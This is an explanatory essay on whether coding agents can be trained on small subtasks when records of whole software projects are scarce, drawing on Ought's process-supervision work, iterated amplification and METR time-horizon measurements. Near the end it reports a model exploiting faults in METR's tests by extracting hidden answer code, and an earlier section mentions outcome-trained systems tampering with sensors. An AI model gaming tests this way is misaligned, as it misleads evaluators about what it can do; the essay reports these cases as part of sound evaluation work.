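# Training AI on Small Subtasks When Examples of Whole Projects Are Scarce

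## Why examples of whole projects are scarce

Training on subtasks is a way to prepare AI models for long pieces of work, such as building and maintaining a program, when few records of such work exist to learn from. A subtask is a smaller piece of a larger task, with its own input, goal and way of checking the result. Developers train a model on many subtasks and rely on the model, or on software around it, to combine them into larger work. Two alternatives are training on whole tasks, from the first request to the final result, and building models that need fewer examples.

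Much of the debate concerns coding agents, which are large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) with tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. These models have learned best where examples are plentiful. There is plenty of finished code but few records of how people developed it over weeks or months, and some forecasters expect that shortage to hold back AI progress.

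### One website, three kinds of data

Suppose a programmer spends two months building a small booking website for a hair salon. Customers pick a day, see the free times and reserve one.

The finished code is the files as they stand on the last day of the project. A model can learn from them what a booking form looks like and how a program looks up Tuesday's free times in a database.

The full record of the work starts much earlier, with the owner's vague request to let people book online and the phone call in which the programmer learns that two stylists share one chair. It includes a first version that let two customers reserve the same time, the test that exposed the mistake, a fix that made the site slow, and a better fix a week later. Nobody could recover this history from the final files, which contain only the working version.

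The same two months also include thousands of small actions, such as finding the function that decides whether a time is free, writing a test that fails when two customers take the same slot, and changing the function until the test passes. Each takes minutes and has a result that someone can check. Similar actions occur in unrelated projects, since an online shop also has to stop two buyers from taking the last item.

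*Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026) describes a real project of about this kind. Over eight days, the project accumulated 54 commits (saved sets of changes) and 25 issues (numbered reports of things to fix). The paper is organized around the issues rather than the list of features because the issues gave a better picture of the work needed to turn a working prototype into something fit for the public.

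Programmers keep more of their history than people in most professions because they use version control, software such as Git that stores successive states of a project as commits. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) points out that each commit comes with its author, its date and a message giving the reason, whereas in science the dead ends and daily corrections mostly vanish. Software should therefore be the easy case, but much of its history is still lost. In *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories* (2012), Negara, Vakilian and colleagues recorded every edit made by 24 programmers over a total of 1,652 hours. Among the 15 whose commits the tool could see, 37% of code changes were overwritten by later edits before the next commit, and most of these lost changes were more than undoing or commenting out code. Version control also kept no record of test runs. The sample is small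 and old, and people who commit more often would lose less, but a typical commit still omits the steps its author took to produce it.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a method for training coding agents. The method tries to rebuild a programmer's process from pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that other programmers review before accepting them. It treats the files the programmer eventually changed as the files the programmer found relevant. That is a sensible guess, but it leaves out any file the programmer opened without finding anything useful. When a commit message is only a word like "fix", a language model writes a fuller one.

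Some evidence suggests that records of how work was done teach models things that the finished work does not. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) gave an NVIDIA model an extra stage of training on software data, once with records of agents at work and once without. After the same further training, the model scored 63.5% on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks with the records and 60.5% without them, compared with 59.7% for a model that skipped the extra stage. The records made up only about a tenth of the extra stage's data. Part of the gain could come from the records resembling the later training. They are also mostly synthetic and cover single tasks, so the result is weak evidence of what a record of two months' work would add.

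### Why so few full records exist

Often nobody keeps a full record of a project. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) studies its authors' own recent projects with coding agents. A computer could have logged this work automatically from start to finish, yet three of the projects had no transcripts and a fourth had only summary data. Conversations between people are even harder to capture. Kim (2026), in *The Conversations Beneath the Code*, argues that public code preserves "artifacts, not deliberation". People discuss the reasons for a design in meetings and chats before anyone opens an editor. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, call open data on exchanges between programmers and their AI tools "starkly lacking".

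Making new records on purpose is slow and expensive. Kim estimates that recording a senior engineer for four hours costs something like $1,000, including a session afterwards in which the engineer watches the recording and explains each decision. At that rate, recording the booking site project, at roughly 320 working hours, would cost about $80,000 and produce one example. It would also take two months regardless of budget, though a buyer could pay for many projects at once.

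Many of the examples that do exist are private. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects, 63% of projects were public but 81.5% of contributions went to private ones, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. AI companies have started to buy private data. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) describes Google's offer to pay app developers for private code and archived projects, and its $10 million purchase of data from the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including emails, chat messages and about 30 million lines of code. The Chinese news agency 财联社 reports in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) that the data company Mercor offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, code history, project tickets and meeting transcripts. Warmly's founder refused. The article uses a login failure to show why such records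 are valuable together. An employee's complaint is in a ticket, the engineers' diagnosis in a chat, the resolution in an email and the repair in the code history, so only someone with all four can follow the case from beginning to end.

Examples of whole projects are scarce partly because AI labs need permission to use them and must pay for them, so money can ease the shortage. Few deals have been made so far, though. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a news summary, one marketplace for the data of closing startups had handled just over 150 deals. It also says that no company has published a test comparing such data with the alternatives.

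Judging the quality of a whole project's record is also hard. When a failing test passes after a small repair, that is decent evidence that the repair worked. But the salon's website might pass all its tests and still be unusable to the owner. Wang and colleagues point out that unit tests (automatic checks on small parts of a program) capture only a narrow notion of correctness. Kim adds that a collection can be useless for training even if 99% of its items are correct, for instance because it covers the wrong sort of work. Records from failed startups are hard to judge for another reason, since a company can fail with excellent or terrible engineering. Small tasks can be hard to check too. Kim cites an audit of AI models' successful bug fixes on a well-known benchmark. In about a third of those cases the bug report revealed the solution, and in nearly another third the tests were too weak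 to confirm the fix. Removing the doubtful cases cut the success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

Some records of the process do survive. Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, stores the versions that contestants save as they work. *TraceML* (2026) uses these to reconstruct how people developed their entries in 134 competitions, with a public score for every step, which few other kinds of work have.

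Small changes, meanwhile, are plentiful. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports 1.3 billion accepted pull requests on GitHub in the year to September 2026, though by the end of that year AI agents were writing the first draft of more than 40% of new ones. Singhal and colleagues kept 12.1 million pull requests after filtering. Developers can also turn one change into several exercises. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes turning pull requests into tasks such as fixing the bug, writing a test that the faulty code fails, and reviewing the change for mistakes.

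### How models learn from records and from feedback

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model that already has general abilities to imitate examples. With the full record of the booking site, the model could imitate the programmer's steps, such as reading the complaint about double bookings, searching for the reservation code, running the tests, and making an edit. If it has just the finished code, it can imitate only the final text of the files.

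In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. RL needs a task and a way to score it, but no human demonstration. Many developers of coding agents first fine-tune a model on examples of successful work, then apply RL with scores from running the code.

Both deal in trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of what an agent saw and did while working on a task, and *daVinci-Dev* writes it as

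τ = (q, R, (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T), y)

Here q is the request, R is the starting code, each a is an action such as a search or an edit, each o is what the agent observes as a result, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Outcome supervision is training feedback that depends only on the final result, y. For the booking site, this might be a single mark after two months for whether the site works. Such a mark is easy to define, but it gives very little guidance about which of several thousand actions deserved credit or blame. Process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps. A reviewer might approve the search for the reservation code and reject the repair that slowed the site down, because it locks the whole calendar for each customer. This feedback is far more informative, but it requires a reviewer who can recognise a good step before seeing the final result.

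Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argued in 2022 that process supervision suits work whose results arrive late or never, such as forecasts decades ahead. They planned to break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, then collect human demonstrations and feedback for those. The system's designer could split the tasks, or the system could split them while working, since dividing up a task is "another subtask, after all".

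### What people mean by decomposition

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks and stating how their results fit together. The Ought proposal uses the idea in three ways, which is perhaps why people easily confuse them.

A developer can train a model on pieces of a project, with separate exercises for finding functions, fixing tests and writing forms. The training may never include an example of a complete website being built.

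A developer can *judge steps* by having the model attempt the entire site and giving feedback on each action. With this method, the model does work on whole projects during training.

A system can also split a task while doing it, which requires no new training. This usually involves a harness, the program around a language model that supplies its inputs and runs its tools. The harness might have one copy of the model plan the booking site, assign the calendar and the payment page to two others, and have a fourth fit the parts together.

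Evidence for one of these practices doesn't necessarily support another. If a model finishes the booking site when a harness hands it one feature at a time, we learn that it can build features under somebody's plan, but not whether practice on features would teach it to draw up the plan or to notice in week five that the plan was wrong. Similarly, if a model improves when reviewers mark its steps on full projects, that doesn't show it could have improved without full projects. Even when a model trained on pieces succeeds, the pieces may not be the reason if it had already read millions of complete programs.

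### How errors add up

In the simplest model of a long project, each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the result. The whole project then succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed at only about 37% of its 100-step projects (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

The formula also gives the number of steps at which success falls to one half. For p = 0.99 that is about 69 steps, and for p = 0.999 about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets a model do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, which is one reason to hope that better training on small actions will improve performance on large projects.

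Some measurements roughly follow this pattern. Kim cites 2025 results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which leading models succeeded at nearly all tasks that take people under four minutes but fewer than a tenth of those that take over four hours. Newer models have moved these limits. Four hours is sixty stretches of four minutes, and an agent with a 0.96 probability of completing each stretch would complete all sixty about 9% of the time. Long tasks may also contain harder steps, which could produce the same results, so the results do not confirm the formula.

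The assumption that steps succeed or fail independently needs testing, because if it is wrong, pⁿ could be too low or too high. If a test catches the double booking and the agent repairs it, the failed step no longer ruins the project, and pⁿ underestimates the chance of success. But a programmer who stores appointment times on the first day without noting the time zone may pass every check that day and still make dozens of later steps harder than they would have been as separate exercises. A value of p measured on those exercises would then be too high for the project.

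## The case for training on small, well-specified actions

Developers who lack records of whole projects can still train a model on the pieces, provided that skill at the pieces adds up to skill at the project. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. Small actions are plentiful, or cheap to generate.
2. People or programs can check whether a model did each one correctly.
3. The same actions recur in many different projects.
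4. Large tasks break down into such actions.
5. Choosing how to break a task down is itself a subtask that a model can learn.

If all five hold, a model could learn to build the salon's booking site from practice at finding functions, writing tests, fixing small faults and making plans, without anyone having to record a two-month project.

For software, the claims about supply, checking and recurrence are fairly safe, because there are millions of pull requests and many come with tests. Some of those tests are weak, but money and engineering can fill much of the gap.

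The case depends mostly on the claim that large tasks break down into small actions. These actions have to be small enough to be plentiful and large enough that someone who sees only one of them can tell good work from bad. The claim is trivially true if keystrokes count as actions, but nobody can judge a single keystroke without knowing what the programmer was trying to do. If a booking site has no pieces of the right size, or nobody can find them in advance, better exercises won't help much. The claim about choosing how to split a project matters almost as much, because if it is false, a person has to plan every project.

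### Tasks without outcomes

Stuhlmüller and Byun gave the fullest early statement of the argument in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They place AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based, depending on how developers supervise them. Process-based systems are built on "human-understandable task decompositions".

They are concerned with long-horizon tasks, by which they mostly mean tasks whose consequences take years to appear, such as setting AI policy. Gathering outcomes for these is "somewhere between expensive and impossible", whereas a developer training a model to keep people watching videos gets results within minutes.

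People sometimes trust work without having seen how similar work turned out. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Breaking long tasks into "independently meaningful" short ones is meant to give people the same kind of reason to trust AI systems.

Their worked example is a literature review by someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. The person first clarifies the question by specifying what kind of iron they mean, what benefits they hope for, and how they will decide. They then search for papers using the question and related terms. For each paper, they check whether it addresses their question or a closely related one, whether its participants were like them, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials,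 and whether its risk of bias is acceptably low. They discard any paper that fails one of these tests and combine the rest into a summary answer that explains the evidence. If no papers remain, they relax the question and search again.

Checking a single paper for a literature review is close to ideal training material. Someone who has never seen the review's question can usually tell within minutes whether a study was a randomised trial, a second person can confirm it, and the same check comes up in most medical reviews. A search that finds 200 papers provides 200 examples of this subtask but only one example of a finished review.

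Other steps are harder to isolate. Whoever relaxes the question needs to know which papers the search found and why they failed, and whoever writes the summary needs all the surviving papers at once. A review can also be poor even if every step is done correctly. For example, a rule that keeps only randomised trials may discard the best evidence on rare side effects, which often comes from larger studies without random assignment. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that the procedure is "far from a great process".

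They also compare the two approaches for a system that answers questions. In the process-based version, developers train separate networks to turn questions into web searches, pick relevant extracts from the results, and condense long answers. Each network learns from human demonstrations or feedback on its own task. In the outcome-based version, one network learns to go from question to answer. A mixed version keeps the separate stages but trains the system to make searches that lead to highly rated final answers. OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, worked this way, and Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most practical systems to be mixtures too.

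Outcomes are available in software, unlike in their main examples. It is clear within months whether a booking site works, and an AI agent may finish its attempt much sooner. However, developers lack examples of how people do the work. The case for small actions in coding therefore depends more on cost and reuse than on missing outcomes.

### Where the idea came from

Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that their essay contained almost no new ideas, and gave most of the credit for any new ones to the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Ought had already spent several years studying whether people can solve hard problems by combining many small, mostly independent contributions from workers who don't know the big picture. This question, which Ought called factored cognition, grew out of Christiano's research.

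Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea of splitting up work with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can give pieces of it to up to 100 fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes and, in the extended version, 100 copies of its own, which makes 10,000 helpers at the second level. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a small example. To multiply 351 by 5019, a person asks one helper for 300 × 5019 and another for 50 × 5019, then asks a third to add those results to 5019. The answer is 1,761,669, and no helper needed to see the original problem. But if the person at the top splits the problem badly, good work by the helpers won't fix the answer.

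Factored cognition was partly a plan for producing training data. The only concrete way Ought knew to turn thinking into data for a model was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. In a 2018 talk, Ought's Stuhlmüller described giving each subquestion to a different person, who would work on it in an isolated workspace for about 15 minutes. Workers could share what they knew only through questions and answers, so no one could build up hidden understanding. The records would include the reasoning that ordinary code histories leave out, though working this way would also change how people reason.

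In the talk, Stuhlmüller also discussed whether large tasks can be broken down. He pointed out that workers in such a system could carry out any algorithm, one small step at a time, so if they fail at a problem, it is because they couldn't find the right procedure by combining short pieces of work. He proposed giving workers the search for a procedure too, with one asking what approach to take and others carrying out the answer. He worried most about problems for which people normally build up concepts over a long time, such as one halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has solved dozens of easier problems, and Stuhlmüller was unsure how a series of newcomers could replace that experience.

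*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned decomposition into a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, passes those to copies of a model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes it slightly better at helping the person with slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person doesn't have to do it every time.

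"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tested amplification on five artificial problems, with a simple program splitting up the questions in place of a person. In one problem, the model had to say where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items. The program splits a question about 40 shuffles into two, first where the item is after 20 shuffles, then where an item starting from that position would be after 20 more. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers to master problems like this. Amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, and the model learned almost as quickly, using about twice the computation per question.

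This greatly reduces what the expert has to supply. The result is weaker evidence for training on pieces alone, because the model still practised on a huge number of complete questions, with answers the system had generated itself. The researchers also knew a correct way to split every problem, which nobody knows for a typical two-month software project. Christiano and colleagues warned that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be "much less efficient than considering the problem holistically".

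OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says the method assumes that a person can identify the smaller components of any piece of the task and can do the smallest pieces. Its example is defending a computer network, which a person might split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. A separate subtask for the interaction is sensible with two parts, but with ten parts there are 45 pairs to consider, plus any larger combinations.

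In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler puts more emphasis on reuse. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a bounded kind of task. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. Training a service for a task in one place also trains it for similar tasks elsewhere. For example, a self-driving car trained only on driving data may respond badly when a child chases a ball into the road, because this rarely happens. But children often chase balls on playgrounds, so a component that learned about human behaviour from many settings could supply what the driving data lacks.

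Drexler expected broad ability to come from many specialised systems, and noted that different networks recognised faces, played Go and translated languages. That expectation looks weaker now that a single language model can translate, write code and hold a conversation. The point about reuse doesn't depend on that expectation, since one model can also use a skill from one project in another.

### Twenty skills and 3.2 million tasks

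A little arithmetic shows why reuse is attractive. Suppose a coding agent needs 20 skills, such as reproducing a reported fault, finding the responsible function, writing a failing test and reviewing an edit. Suppose also that each task uses five of them in a particular order, with repeats allowed. The number of possible tasks is

20 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 20⁵ = 3,200,000

If each task filled one four-hour session, recording one example of every task would cost $3.2 billion at Kim's estimate of $1,000 a session. A thousand examples of each skill would be 20,000 short exercises. The gap grows quickly as tasks get longer, because there are 64 million sequences of six skills. Adding a twenty-first skill creates 884,101 new sequences of five but requires only another thousand exercises.

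But this comparison overstates the advantage of small actions. Many of the sequences are useless, such as those that review an edit before making it. And a model trained on whole tasks doesn't need an example of each one, because it might generalise from a few thousand to the rest. So the arithmetic is a good reason not to collect every possible task, but it doesn't justify avoiding whole tasks.

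A more serious problem is that a model trained on 20 separate sets of exercises may learn all 20 skills without learning how to combine them. To combine them, it has to pick a sensible sequence out of millions. It also has to work from its own earlier results, which may contain mistakes, but the exercises always started from clean code. If the test it wrote in the second step checks the wrong function, for example, the model has to detect the error and go back.

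Developers could also train the skill of choosing the next step, as Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest. Examples would be hard to find, because people reveal how they choose steps while working on whole tasks, and records of that work are scarce. But plans are much shorter than projects, so an engineer could write dozens of them in the time it takes to build one site, and the amplification experiments suggest that a model may need fewer examples of how to split a task than of complete answers. Plans are hard to check, though. An engineer can often spot a terrible plan for the booking site on the first day, but the difference between a decent plan and a good one may not show until the site is nearly finished.

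### Safety as a separate reason

Ought had another reason to prefer small, supervised steps, which would apply even if data were abundant. Developers who train on outcomes must rely on approximate measures of what they want, and a capable enough system might learn to raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped to avoid this by building systems from components whose roles people understand, and judging each component by how well it fills its role. They conceded that this would be hard to maintain, because developers could "almost always do better through end-to-end training" on any single metric. A team might start with a sensible decomposition, then adjust all the parts together to improve the whole system's score, and the parts would soon stop making sense separately. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go and chess at expert level, has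 a component that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. Because its developers trained all the components together, that component need not represent the game in a way people could understand.

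## The case for training on whole tasks

Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that end-to-end training (training on the whole task, with no separately trained parts) almost always does better on any single metric. For long projects, its supporters can make the stronger claim that some of the necessary abilities appear only in full-length work, so no collection of short examples contains them.

One such ability is keeping track of a project. By the fifth week of the booking site, the programmer knows that the owner has changed her mind about deposits and that nobody has tried the site on a phone yet. An exercise in fixing one function either leaves out such facts or supplies them in the instructions, in which case the model practises reading a summary without having to keep one itself.

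An hour-long exercise also ends too soon to teach a model to notice that an early choice was wrong. Suppose the programmer designs the database so that each appointment has one stylist, and in week six the owner mentions that weddings need two. The design had passed every check at the time. Deciding what to do next is hard to teach for the same reason, because whether two days spent on better tests were worthwhile depends on what goes wrong in the following month.

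Suppose the project consists of 5,000 actions and a developer trains a model on excerpts of 50 consecutive actions. Two actions can appear in the same excerpt only if they are fewer than 50 steps apart. Of the 12.5 million pairs of actions in the project, only about 244,000, or 2%, meet that condition, so the model is never trained on an excerpt containing both actions in the other 98% of pairs.

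Most of those pairs are unrelated. Notes also help. If the programmer writes "weddings may need two stylists" in a file on day 3, anyone who opens the file on day 40 can use the fact immediately. But someone has to think to write the note, and the programmer learns only in later weeks which notes were worth writing.

### The long-form data bottleneck

In 2025 a writer on the forum LessWrong used this view to challenge *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI can do expert researchers' coding, much faster and more cheaply, by March 2027. Its forecasters extrapolated the trend in time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. They thought AI would need a horizon of about six months on real work to do that coding. The writer replied that past gains came from larger training runs and then from fine-tuning and RL, and that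 more of the same wouldn't be enough for six-month projects. The writer argued that the main difficulty at that length is how much information a model can reason over.

The writer estimated this amount in tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process. Over six months, a researcher might read a fifth of the text in 100 papers (450,000 tokens), work with 20,000 lines of code (200,000), read the logs of several experiments a day (1.2 million) and receive comments from colleagues (510,000). These add up to 2.36 million tokens. The writer assumed that summaries could replace half of them, which leaves roughly a million.

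These inputs are guesses, but the bigger problem is that the estimate counts everything a researcher comes across in six months, which is far more than anyone needs at once. Programmers search for the function they need instead of keeping 20,000 lines of code in mind, and an agent with a search tool can do the same.

The writer also gave a mathematical reason for expecting trouble with long inputs. A language model's attention mechanism gives each token in the input a weight, and the weights add up to 1. With N tokens the average weight is 1/N, so the writer concluded that attention must get thinner as the input grows. But a low average doesn't prevent one token from getting a large weight. The model computes the weights from scores, and if one token's score is higher than all the others by g, and the others are equal, its weight is

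w = eᵍ / (eᵍ + N − 1)

For this token to get half of the total, g has to be about 6.9 when N is a thousand and 13.8 when N is a million, so a thousand times as much text requires only twice the gap in scores. The formula doesn't make it unavoidable that models get worse with long inputs, although they often do. The writer cites a fall to 60% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on simple recall at 128,000 tokens.

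The writer accepted that search, summaries and selective attention might be enough in principle, since people have tiny working memories and seem to manage with something similar. But the writer objected that AI systems apply these methods by crude rules, such as summarising the oldest text first, and need the right data to learn to use them flexibly. According to the writer, that data is workflow records, which contain the full sequence of inputs, attempts and feedback behind a result. Hardly any public records of this kind cover months of work.

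The argument that shorter examples aren't enough rests partly on an analogy. A model trained only on separate three-word phrases, such as "the red ball", wouldn't learn enough grammar to handle a 300-word paragraph. Similarly, the writer saw no reason to expect a model trained on texts of a few thousand tokens to reason reliably over a million.

The claim about phrases is surely right, because three words are too few to contain a pronoun and the earlier sentence that explains it, or a claim and the objection to it. But a text of a few thousand tokens contains many such pairs, and many models have also trained on much longer texts, including parts of novels and long discussions in which programmers discover that an old decision was a mistake. So the analogy holds only if months of work contain kinds of connection that never occur in shorter work. There may be some, such as the gradual discovery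 that a design suits nobody, but we can't tell from the analogy how many.

The writer's other argument compares two imaginary datasets. One contains finished research papers, and the other adds the earlier papers that each author drew on. A model could learn from the first that a paper's literature review shapes its experiment, and could also learn from the second that old experiments inspire new ones. This is plausible, and the small gain that Singhal and colleagues got from records of agents at work gives it some support. But the second dataset consists of published papers and their references, so building it wouldn't require following a researcher for six months. The argument therefore supports linking existing records, such as commits and the bug reports they address, more than it supports recording whole projects.

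The writer dismissed synthetic data because models can't yet do long projects well, which is why they need training. RL avoids part of this problem because it doesn't need records of human work. Developers can give a model tasks that it completes some of the time, reinforce the successful attempts, and then move on to slightly longer tasks.

The supply of useful training tasks is smaller than it might seem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Common forms of RL compare several attempts at the same task, so a model learns only from the tasks with mixed results. A model that never finishes a six-month project would learn nothing from attempting one if its only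 feedback was the final result.

All of this is uncertain. The resulting delay could last anywhere from a few years to several decades, depending on how many records a model needs and how good they have to be.

### How end-to-end systems took over translation

Supporters of end-to-end training can also appeal to history. Speech recognition once relied on separate models of sounds, pronunciation and word order, and computer vision relied on features such as edges and corners that engineers chose by hand. During the 2010s, single networks that learned to go from input to output took over in both fields. The same happened in translation, where researchers also measured how the result depended on the amount of data.

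Until about 2016, the leading translation systems built their translations from short phrases. To build a system for English to Spanish, developers started with a large collection of sentences in both languages. One program estimated which English words matched which Spanish ones. Another used the matches to compile a table of short phrases and their likely translations. Separate models scored how natural the Spanish was and how much the word order had changed. To translate a sentence, the system looked for the combination of phrases with the best overall score. It handled short phrases well but often missed connections between words far apart in a sentence.

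Neural translation replaced these parts with one network that learned to produce the Spanish sentence directly from the English one. In 2016, Google reported that its new neural system made about 60% fewer errors than its phrase-based one.

In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles compared phrase-based and neural systems for translating English to Spanish, using different amounts of training data. They used BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. With 0.4 million words of translated text, the phrase-based system scored 16.4 and the neural system scored 1.6, too low to be useful. With 24 million words the neural system was slightly ahead, and with all 386 million it scored 31.1 to the phrase-based system's 28.4.

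The phrase-based system could also use data that the neural one couldn't. Its model of natural Spanish learned from text in Spanish alone, which is much easier to find than translations. When Koehn and Knowles added more Spanish text, the system's score rose from 28.4 to 30.4. Developers of coding agents similarly have plenty of data for subtasks but little for whole projects.

At 25 words a sentence, 24 million words is about a million examples. A million records of projects like the booking site would cost $80 billion at Kim's rates. Developers would need far fewer records than that, because a project contains much more information than a sentence. The threshold can also fall. In 2019 Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that carefully tuned neural systems could beat phrase-based ones with far less data than people had thought. Still, end-to-end translation systems won after developers had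 collected huge numbers of complete examples, and developers haven't yet done that for long software projects.

The definition of a whole task also matters. Developers of the early neural systems no longer divided sentences into phrases, but their systems still translated one sentence at a time, so a novel was thousands of separate tasks.

### How long a task can models complete?

The growth of time horizons has so far sped up since 2025. It should have slowed if a shortage of long records were already holding models back.

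To measure horizons, METR times or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are easy to split up. Debugging of this kind requires many of the things that supporters of whole-task training say short examples lack.

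METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon, measured by the same kind of task length, of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon rose about seventeenfold in 15 months, though METR changed its set of tasks in between. Faisal reports that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

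The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human completion times were all off by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

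The same proportional increase in task length, measured in human time, doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. The gains since GPT-5 are all above that range, so this effect doesn't account for them.

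Long tasks are also scarce in the tests. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and human times in the new set are mostly estimates. Cheating makes the measurements even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that showed the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours with these attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Such exploits are a problem for whole-task training too, since feedback based only on the final score would reward them.

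The measurements don't refute the LessWrong argument, because its main claim is about projects of several months. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, or 26 times the current horizon. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach six-month projects in about 17 months. But a shortage that gets worse as tasks get longer should probably have slowed this growth somewhat by now. Agents have also completed some much larger projects with very clear specifications. By February 2026 they had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run), either of which would take a person weeks or months.

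### Real work is harder

Models do much worse on the tasks that people give them at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived those estimates from general benchmark scores, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but the gap is probably real. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

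The difficulty of checking answers explains these failures better than length alone, since the same kinds of model complete much longer tasks in METR's tests. RL works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits RL with driving the gains in coding and mathematics. In the same update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If checking is the main obstacle, better ways to judge results will help more than recordings of long projects.

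Supporters of whole-task training can reasonably reply that a nine-minute job at a company may depend on months of conversations and earlier decisions, which the employee who assigns it knows. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR compares its horizons to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do. Real work may therefore be hard because it requires knowledge from the rest of the project, which full records would contain.

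### What produced the longer horizons

Horizons grow for many reasons, and either kind of training could be responsible. Suppose a developer trains a model only on small actions and cuts its error rate per step to a tenth of what it was. By the formula pⁿ, the model can now do tasks about ten times as long without having practiced long ones. Another developer might get the same improvement by training on whole tasks, which teach the model to recover from its mistakes. METR's measurements would look the same in both cases.

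Companies also change several things between models, including size, training text and harness. ryan_greenblatt observed that large increases in RL produced no very large jumps in 2025, so the amount of RL alone doesn't explain much either. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on short and long tasks with equal computation, as a few controlled experiments with smaller models have roughly done.

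AI companies have published little about how long their training tasks are. OpenAI gave a partial account when it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It had trained the model to work across several context windows. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. When the window is nearly full, the model condenses the history of its work and continues from the shorter version. OpenAI reported that the model could work on one task over millions of tokens and had kept going for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

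This directly trains a model to keep track of long work, which favours the whole-task view. But it also lets a model work on a project larger than its context window, so the LessWrong writer's million tokens don't all have to fit at once. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't specify how long the training tasks were or whether any came from records of people's projects.

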